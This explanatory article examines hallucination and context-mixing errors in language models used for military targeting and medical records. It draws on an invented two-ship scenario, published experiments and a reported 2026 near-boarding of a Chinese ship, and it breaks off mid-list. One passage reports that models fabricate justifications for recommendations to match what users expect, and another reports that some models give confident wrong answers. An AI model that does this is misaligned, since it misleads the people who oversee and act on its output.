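# Hallucination and context-mixing errors in AI used for military and other life-and-death decisions

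## The errors, and the decisions they can reach

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Armed forces use these models to summarise intelligence and draft reports, and doctors use them to write up consultations. Most of the output is correct, but some is false, and the wording doesn't show which. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although none of its sources supports it. A context-mixing error occurs when a model takes a fact or an instruction from its sources and attaches it to the wrong ship, patient, order or day. People may act on either kind of error if it ends up in a target list or a medical record.

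### How a language model writes

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, which are mostly short words and parts of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and no step in this process checks whether the sentence is true.

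The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the program over a very large body of text and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. In post-training, they adjust it again so that it answers questions, follows instructions and produces fewer falsehoods. Anything newer than the training text has to reach the model through its context window, which is the text it can use at one time, including instructions, documents and the earlier conversation. Many systems add retrieval, in which software searches a database for passages related to the question and puts them in the window.

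In military and medical work, the context window usually matters more than the training data, which does not contain a ship's position this morning or the blood pressure a nurse took an hour ago. But the window is one continuous run of text. Reports on different ships, orders for different units and notes from different days follow one another, and often only the wording shows which details belong to which ship, unit or day.

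### Two ships and two orders

An invented case shows what can go wrong. On a Tuesday morning a naval headquarters uses a model to draft a briefing on two merchant ships, the *Alder* and the *Bronte*. The context window holds six texts:

- A patrol aircraft's report from 06:00 on Tuesday: the *Alder* is heading north at 12 knots with long crates on its deck.
- A post by an anonymous social media account, from 05:00 on Tuesday: the *Bronte* is carrying missile parts.
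- A harbour log with two entries: on Monday at 18:00 the *Bronte* lay at anchor outside the harbour, and on Tuesday at 04:00 it left, sailing west.
- An entry in a ship register: the owner of the *Alder* is a company under sanctions. The company sold the ship last year and nobody updated the register.
- The watch order: follow the *Alder*, staying at least five nautical miles away.
- The boarding order: prepare a plan to stop and board the *Bronte*.

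Each sentence below could turn up in the draft, and each is wrong for a different reason.

| Error | Sentence in the draft | What the six texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The *Alder* has switched off its tracking transmitter." | Nothing about a transmitter |
| Context mixing: wrong object | "The *Bronte* has long crates on its deck." | The crates are on the *Alder* |
| Context mixing: wrong task | "Staff are planning to stop and board the *Alder*." | The boarding order concerns the *Bronte* |
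| Context mixing: wrong source | "A patrol aircraft reports missile parts on the *Bronte*." | The claim comes from an anonymous account |
| Context mixing: wrong time | "The *Bronte* is at anchor outside the harbour." | That was true on Monday evening |
| Stale record, repeated faithfully | "A company under sanctions owns the *Alder*." | Exactly that, in an entry a year out of date |

The four context-mixing sentences contain no invented details. The crates, missile parts, anchorage and boarding plan all appear in the context window, so a reviewer who only searches the documents for "crates" will find them and miss the error. To catch it, the reviewer has to check that the documents link the crates to the same ship, source and hour as the sentence does. The errors can also reinforce each other. If the model places the crates on the *Bronte* and attributes the missile rumour to the aircraft,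 it turns an anonymous post into an apparent sighting of a weapons shipment.

The register entry needs a different remedy because the sentence drawn from it matches the document, so comparing the draft with the document won't expose the error. Provenance might help, meaning a record of which source each statement came from and how old that source is. An officer who sees that the ownership entry is several years old has a reason to call someone to check.

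Researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define it as a plausible falsehood and note a common division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Most context-mixing errors would be intrinsic. Read literally, the definition of extrinsic hallucination would also cover naming the old owner of the *Alder*, even though the model copied the register entry correctly. That is a poor way to sort errors for fixing them, because retraining the model would not correct the register.

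### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their explanation for why a model that can output "I don't know" gives a date instead has two parts, one about pretraining and one about tests.

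The pretraining part links writing to a simpler job, sorting. Imagine a large pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and a program that has to label each one. Any language model can do this job. Take the probability that the model gives to a statement, and label the statement "valid" if the probability exceeds a threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper proves that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

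error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration. When both the ratio and δ are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

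This is why models that almost never misspell a word still get dates wrong. Spelling follows rules that a program can learn from examples, but birthdays don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the problem with pet photographs. Given enough labelled pictures, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will let it work out an animal's birthday.

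The paper estimates how often such errors should occur from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. It draws on Alan Turing's finding that the share of one-off items in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

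The theorem is narrower than the claim that "hallucination is inevitable", which Kalai and colleagues reject. It concerns models before post-training, and the 20% figure also assumes arbitrary facts with no pattern. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The birthday argument bears more directly on the invented transmitter, a detail the model had no information about. It doesn't explain the error about the crates on the *Bronte*, because the right answer was in the context window.

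Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, and the second part of the explanation is about why it only partly does. Developers choose between models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Of ten popular tests that the paper examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule a guess can only help. OpenAI gives figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

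| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy alone o4-mini wins, with almost three times as many false answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to score accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

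p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expression by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. A headquarters that wanted 99% confidence before adding a ship to a target list would have to deduct 99 points for a wrong answer.

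On OpenAI's figures, the ranking reverses once errors carry more than a small penalty. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. A program that always abstained would do better than both, with a score of 0. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, because their instructions didn't mention a penalty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran the test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule written into each. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough to keep any of them from scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The same paper tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two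 answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary questions, the safeguard raised the score with a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52 but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

That is decent evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution. It is weaker evidence that changing the scores would produce models that hallucinate less, since the experiment trained no new model and OpenAI concedes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Models have also improved since then. In current results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Claude Fable 5.2 highest for accuracy, at 79%, and two versions of Gemini 4 lowest for hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, judging by its name a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a small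 model may find it easier to recognise its limits. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how far to trust its answer.

Kalai and colleagues accept that adding search reduces hallucinations, but point out that tests graded only as right or wrong still reward guessing when the search finds no firm answer. Such searches are common in military intelligence because the other side hides information.

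### From raw data to a strike, and from a consultation to a treatment

Most of the military software at issue is decision support. It analyses data and recommends actions but does not fire weapons, and a person formally decides what to do. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir for combining intelligence data and planning strikes. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes how the system's recommendations pass up a chain of command for approval.

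*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example of how such a system could run. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby into a ranked target list. Each entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or other weapons platforms with suitable munitions. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options using only what is already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk that the target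 escapes.

Language models can be used at several of these points. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence, including models that draft briefings and reports, from systems that nominate targets. The paper notes that both kinds can make the same mistake with the same degree of inaccuracy, but their outputs carry different weight. The false crates on the *Bronte* would be a minor flaw in a background paper, but on a target list they would be a reason to attack.

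The two are not well separated in practice, though, because one system's report can become another's raw data. Suppose the briefing with the false aircraft sighting goes into a database on Tuesday. On Wednesday a targeting system retrieves it and ranks the *Bronte* high, citing a naval headquarters as its source. The officer who approves the strike sees a ranking, a confidence level and a respectable source, but not the anonymous post. To find the post, the officer would have to open the briefing and then its source documents.

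Two features of language models make this worse. First, as Küsters and Conradie observe, they present wrong recommendations in the same fluent, well-organised prose as right ones, so readers can't detect an error from the wording. Second, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that models also fabricate justifications for their recommendations, and that these tend to match what the user expects rather than how the output was produced. An officer who asks why the *Bronte* ranks so high may therefore get a hallucinated justification for the original error. People are already prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

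Probasco and colleagues also describe demonstrations of an all-purpose assistant that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. They object that nobody can validate a tool whose use has no clear limits. Validating a tool means showing by tests that it works well enough for one stated use. Such an assistant also seems likely to make wrong-task errors, since the orders for all those jobs may share one context window.

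The medical route is shorter but follows the same pattern. Software records and transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note, the doctor signs it, and it goes into the patient's record. Weeks later another doctor, who was not in the room, reads the record and prescribes. If the patient said that her mother is allergic to penicillin and the note records the allergy as the patient's own, that is a wrong-object error, and it may deny her the best drug for an infection. The reverse error, recording the patient's allergy as her mother's, could kill her. An old medication list that the software copies into the new note corresponds to the ship register.

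In both settings, an error that someone catches before it does harm is a near miss. The signature and the approval are meant to catch errors before they injure anyone, and how well they work depends partly on how many items people have to sign or approve.

### Error rate and volume

A system that is right 99% of the time and handles 1,000 items a day makes an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day with none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, which is one error-free day in roughly 63 years. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The register's mistake about the *Alder* will recur in every report on that ship, so some days will have few errors and others many more than ten, though the average stays the same.

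The error rate also depends on what counts as an item. A briefing with 20 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. A supplier who quotes the rate per statement and an officer who thinks in whole briefings will have quite different ideas of how reliable the same product is.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the true rate varies with the model, the task and the documents. Even easy questions do not guarantee a rate that low. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The test does not resemble an intelligence briefing, so the figure does not transfer, but it shows how far even a leading model that is usually right can be from always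 right.

Better models lower the error rate, but the number of errors may not fall if faster systems process more items. If the rate falls to 0.1% while the number of items grows to 10,000 a day, the expected number of errors is still ten. Many will be harmless, such as a ship's speed that is off by a knot. Human review removes some of the others, but a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten still misses one a day, or 365 a year. At two minutes an item, checking 1,000 items a day takes more than 33 hours of work, and leaves little time to trace a claim about the *Bronte* back to an anonymous account.

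## Experiments on how language models mix up contexts

When a model assigns the *Alder*'s crates to the *Bronte*, the right answer is in its context window. Researchers have built controlled tests for such errors, in which they write every needed fact into the window and ask a question with one correct answer. Because they wrote the text themselves, they can tell whether a wrong answer is invented or is a real item from the wrong time, object or speaker.

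### One ship, many positions

The plainest of these tests works like a ship's log. Suppose a headquarters tracks three ships on a map divided into squares. It instructs a model to follow their positions and then supplies these reports, oldest first:

*Alder* C4; *Bronte* F2; *Alder* C5; *Cressida* A7; *Bronte* F3; *Cressida* A6; *Alder* D5; *Bronte* G3; *Alder* D6; *Cressida* B6; *Bronte* G4; *Cressida* B5.

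The final question is where each ship is now. The right answers are D6, G4 and B5. A model that answers C5 for the *Alder* has given that ship's position from two reports earlier.

With so few reports, most models get this right. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, made the log much longer. They replaced the ships with 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "landform", and gave each between 3 and 400 successive values, shuffled together. They took the idea from psychology, where proactive interference means that older memories get in the way of newer ones. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much between 4 and 40 updates as between 40 and 400. Large models declined more slowly than small ones. Mid-sized models started at 100% accuracy and, with one exception, fell to zero by 400 updates.

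Adding updates also lengthens the text, which alone might have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore ran a version that kept the text the same length and changed only the number of values to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time when asked about two labels but less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46. An officer could therefore get a correct position for one ship but mostly wrong positions when asking about the whole fleet from the same log.

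Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models with up to 300 values per label, and also asked for the first value. As the number of updates grew, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% on first values and from 94% to 3% on latest values. All 39 models did better on first values, but anyone tracking a ship needs its latest position.

They also sorted 9,753 wrong answers about the latest value of a label, including some from 15 more models. In 56% of these, the model gave an earlier value of the right label, and in 43% it gave no value. Fewer than 1% were values from another label, and 0.2% were made-up values. Wang and Sun, who tested a different set of models, found more made-up values at the highest loads. In the 2026 test, more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

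The low rate of wrong-label answers may not carry over to ships. "Visual art" and "landform" are hard to confuse, while two freighters in the same strait have similar positions, speeds and cargoes.

### How old reports win

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text in its context window. Before writing each token, it scores every earlier token by how well it matches the information needed at the current step. An exponential function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model draws information from each token in proportion to its share.

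Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, a study that the US Army and Navy helped to fund, use a stripped-down version of this process to explain the errors. In their version, the chance that the model copies a value equals that value's share of attention. Suppose the latest report on the *Alder* scores higher than the old ones by a margin m, and the k old reports all score the same. Then

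P(latest) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + k).

If the *Alder* reports every ten minutes and the margin is 3, the chance of a correct answer falls as follows:

| Time since the first report | Old reports | Chance of the latest position |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 87% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 63% |
| 24 hours | 144 | 12% |

The latest report keeps the same score, but the old reports together outweigh it. For it to keep 95% of the attention, its margin over each old one would have to grow from 4.0 after half an hour to 7.9 after a day. The percentages only illustrate the effect, because a real model has many layers, each with several sets of attention scores.

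Guo and colleagues also looked for the effect inside working models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to identify the current value. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85% and 82%. With the labels shuffled as a check, it gave 3% to 6%. Information about the current value was therefore still present at the end of the computation. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones.

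Those measurements show only that attention and errors are correlated. For firmer evidence, the researchers directly raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B. A cruder adjustment, the same for every input, barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. The method also needs a program that can already identify the current value, so it's more useful for testing the explanation than for fixing the errors.

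Mentioning an old value again can make a model more likely to give it as the answer, even when the mention says the value is out of date. In one comparison, a dialogue included a remark that named an earlier preference and said it no longer applied. Qwen answered with an old preference in 15% of cases when the remark was far from the question and in 37% when it was close. GPT-4o never did. For a weaker model, a late line noting that the *Alder* is no longer in C4 might make C4 the more likely answer.

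### Long and cluttered windows

Models can confuse similar items in a text even when none is an update of another. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding one sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. The question asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. Chroma, which makes retrieval software, then added up to four decoys. One attributed different advice to a college professor, another to a high school classmate, and a third gave advice that the speaker no longer believed in. These correspond closely to wrong-source and wrong-time errors. One decoy lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the drop grew as the text got longer.

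When they failed, Claude models tended to answer that they couldn't find the advice, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A military user would much prefer the first kind of failure.

In a more realistic test, Chroma used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while a second version contained only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history contained no dates, although it did.

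Chroma's business gives it a reason to favour short, well-chosen inputs, but other research has also found that models do worse with longer ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, and one model lost nothing. Longer texts also led many models to invent more. Llama 3.3 70B made up answers about things absent from the documents 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

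According to The Decoder, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind has explained that a model has to divide its attention across everything in its context window. In the formula, each unrelated sentence adds a little to the denominator. This can't be the full explanation, because Chroma also found that all 18 models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which doesn't change the amount of text. Chroma doesn't propose a mechanism for this.

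### Shared names and speakers

Language models have more trouble keeping apart two people with the same name than two labels. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, collected Wikipedia articles on different people and things that share a name, and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The leading models of the time often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) had models write biographies for 500 ambiguous names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries. Some biographies combined true statements about several people into a life that nobody had lived, an error that checking each sentence separately would miss.

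A small test suggests that a second model does not reliably catch the first one's errors. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, 372 pairs of similar author names and asked whether each pair was one person. Both models answered yes with at least 80% confidence for seven pairs. One of those pairs was two different researchers, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who had worked with the same colleagues. Seven pairs are too few to give an error rate, but the shared colleagues misled both models, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent judgments would have been.

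Sometimes the software that feeds the model mixes up contexts before the model starts. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) studied the memory of personal assistants, where a program files each new fact under a heading and retires the previous fact under that heading. If the program wrongly files two things together, an update to one retires the current fact about the other, so the model never sees it. With false merges set at 5%, about 6% of questions lost their current answer, and at 20%, 22.5% did. The opposite mistake, filing facts separately when they belong together, leaves both in view, so a reader can at least notice that they conflict.

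A language model can also get who said what wrong because the transcript it summarises already credits words to the wrong speaker. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested transcription systems on an error rate that counts both misheard words and words credited to the wrong speaker. On the hardest recordings, the ElevenLabs service had an error rate of 44% within a single recording, and the rate was about 30 percentage points higher when the service had to tell the same speakers apart across several recordings. Another system, ThyVoice, had a higher error rate within a single recording, at 54%, but its rate rose by only 1.5 points across several.

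Chat models have a speaker problem of their own, which is telling the user's words from their own earlier replies.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and cut each into pieces that together held the same information. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, issuing software commands, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 conversations.

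In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long Jay will take to have 60. Since 8 melt each hour, Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the divided version, the melting is mentioned last. A model that answers as soon as it has the first two numbers will write "three hours", and that wrong answer will already be in its context window when it is told about the melting.

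On average, the models lost 39% of their score when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. Rewording wasn't the main cause, since the same pieces in a single message gave 95% of the original score. The models kept most of their ability but became much less consistent. In the best tenth of runs for each instruction, scores fell by only 16%, while the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Removing the randomness from the choice of tokens helped little.

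Laban and colleagues trace the failures to four behaviors. The models propose full answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on those answers, even when the answers are wrong. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle. They also write long replies, which add more assumptions and make it harder to separate them from the user's requirements. In an intelligence task, a model could make an assumption in its second reply and, by its sixth, present it as information an officer had supplied.

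The best evidence that the history itself does harm comes from a smaller test of remedies on four of the tasks. GPT-4o's scores were:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each message repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces again in a last message | 76.6 |

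The final message in the last row contains everything the model needs, as does the list in the second row. The last row's score is still 14 points lower, and the difference is that the context window already holds the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts.

A language model generates text from everything in its context, including its own earlier output. Ordinary generation has no step that deletes a wrong statement, so the statement stays in the context, where it competes for attention with the facts it contradicts, and anything the model builds on it repeats the error.

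Guo and colleagues recorded such a mistake in a recent model. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels among 16 storage slots, and asked which parcel a given slot held at the end. Some entries were cancelled or were only rehearsals, and the instructions explained how to treat them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 worked backwards through the log and traced the parcel's last 210 moves correctly, but missed a move at operation 514. Because each step built on the previous one, it then followed the wrong slot back to the start and named the wrong parcel.

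Across 40 such logs, Opus 4.8 answered correctly 18 times, named a parcel that had previously been in the slot 13 times, and reached the length limit 9 times. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly 9 times. The task is harder than finding a ship's latest position because the model has to work out an answer that no line of the log states. The results are therefore better evidence about errors that accumulate than about models attending to old values.

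### Are the tests artificial, and have newer models solved them?

Real logs don't contain 400 successive values of "visual art", and few users reveal a task one clause at a time. Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are unlike natural ones. In response, they divided 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when an instruction was split into only two. They also argue that their set-up made the task easier for the models, because every conversation ended with all the information provided, which may not happen in real conversations.

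In their translation test, where each message added two sentences to the document, the two models did about as well as when they received the whole document at once, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. So giving a model information in pieces should do less harm to a briefing that only adds one ship after another than to an assessment that each new report can overturn.

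Real questions give similar results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This drop is harder to interpret because the follow-ups are different questions, and some may be more difficult.

The objection about newer models has more force. Guo and colleagues built 36 conversations in which a record, such as the storage bin for a delivery, took 256 old values before its current one. They then asked for the current value alone:

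| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The three newer models reasoned at length before answering, while the older two could write at most a sentence. In Wang and Sun's tests, such reasoning had not helped earlier reasoning models. The newer models' results suggest that leading models can now find a single latest value among hundreds of old ones.

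Language models also did well when they had to choose what to do. Guo and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on planning tasks whose requirements kept changing. Each model chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining replies were cut off, missing or in the wrong format, and no readable answer was wrong.

Models in Chattaraj and Raj's test still had more difficulty when asked for many values at once. The test summarised each model's accuracy across all update counts in a score with a maximum of about 188. For latest values, GPT-5 scored 99 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, the highest of the 39 models. Performance evidently depends a great deal on the developer and the version, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

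Models have improved less in conversations. Laban's team repeated its experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller average loss of 11.7% when ten models answered factual questions using retrieved documents. They tested a different task and mostly smaller models, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 33%.

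Telling a model to ignore old information does little. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all earlier values of a label. With 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting an invented question and answer, as if the model had finished one task and was starting another. With 150 updates, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it had with 30 to 45. But this method works by making the model give less weight to everything before the break, so it doesn't help an analyst who needs the ship's whole track.

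Clear wording helps more, at least for capable models. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80% to 98.5% when a late mention of an old preference included a statement that it no longer applied, so some of the original errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, similarly attribute the loss of performance on divided instructions to a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They report a method that recovers much of the loss. Handa and Azad found that repeating earlier messages nearly removed the loss for some retrieval systems, though not for others.

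Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught models to answer an instruction divided across several messages as they would answer the complete one, which restored 92% to 100% of the single-message score. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues note that leading models still do worse when an instruction is divided.

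These results make it hard to claim that context mixing is a fixed limit of language models. They also give users little assurance about a particular system, since Guo and colleagues state that their tests don't estimate how often deployed systems fail. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, whose developers have since released stronger models, both answered all 40 parcel questions correctly when the researchers gave them the final contents of the slots instead of the log. Similarly, an ordinary database can look up a ship's latest position and pass it to the model, provided that it has filed each report under the right ship.

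## The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. This ship was real, unlike the invented *Alder* and *Bronte*. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, citing four unnamed people. They described how the false claim reached the forces, but their account isn't detailed enough to establish exactly what mistake the model made.

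### What CNN reported

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces began planning to intercept the ship.

The analyst worked at US Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in the Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that the chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic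 signals) and reached its false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also reports both steps and adds that the analyst did not notice the error.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air by the time officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces a long passage of CNN's text, places the discovery just before the planned operation. The operation stopped there, so the episode was a near miss. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying.

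### How the claim gained authority

While the claim was still in the chat window, the analyst knew it was one chatbot's answer to one question and could have dropped it without harm.

The second use of AI gave the claim the layout and stock phrases of an intelligence report, which officers associate with trained analysts and with review. Schuler writes that this familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. The formatting added no evidence, and telling a model to format a finding does not make it check the finding. The rewrite may also have removed hedges, which chatbot answers sometimes contain. Nobody has published either text, so whether that happened here is unknown.

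*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, notes that US Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. The analyst belonged to a Pacific headquarters, so the report probably passed from one command to another and reached officers who had never met the analyst and saw the finished text without the chat behind it.

The preparations could then have made the claim more convincing. A boarding team ordered to get ready has good reason to assume that somebody has confirmed the intelligence, and asking whether anyone has becomes more awkward as more aircraft take off.

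The claim was also plausible. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean late in 2025 and seized Chinese-made components thought to be bound for Iran's missile program. An officer who knew of that operation would not have found another such shipment strange. And during a war, ignoring a true report about nuclear components could be far worse than chasing a false one.

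A check of the underlying intelligence stopped the operation. In the published accounts, this is the only time anyone compared the claim with its sources. Officials learned only then that AI had been involved, which suggests that the report either did not disclose it or did so where readers would miss it. None of the accounts explains what prompted the check. It may have been a routine review held before every boarding, which would be a real safeguard, though it would be better to hold it before the aircraft took off. Or one officer may have happened to have doubts, in which case the military was lucky that the error was caught.

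### Invention, bad inference or careless method

Most of the coverage treats the error as a hallucination. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes the technology publication Ars Technica making a similar claim. But CNN itself writes that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", which would also describe a model that found real cargo in its sources and misjudged what it was for.

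Suppose the manifest lists forty vacuum pumps for a dairy in Iran. Dairies use vacuum pumps, and so do plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. A model could get from there to a nuclear weapons program in several ways:

- It writes that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts, which no source mentions. This is a hallucination.
- It finds an intercepted conversation about centrifuge parts on another ship and attaches them to this one. This is a context-mixing error.
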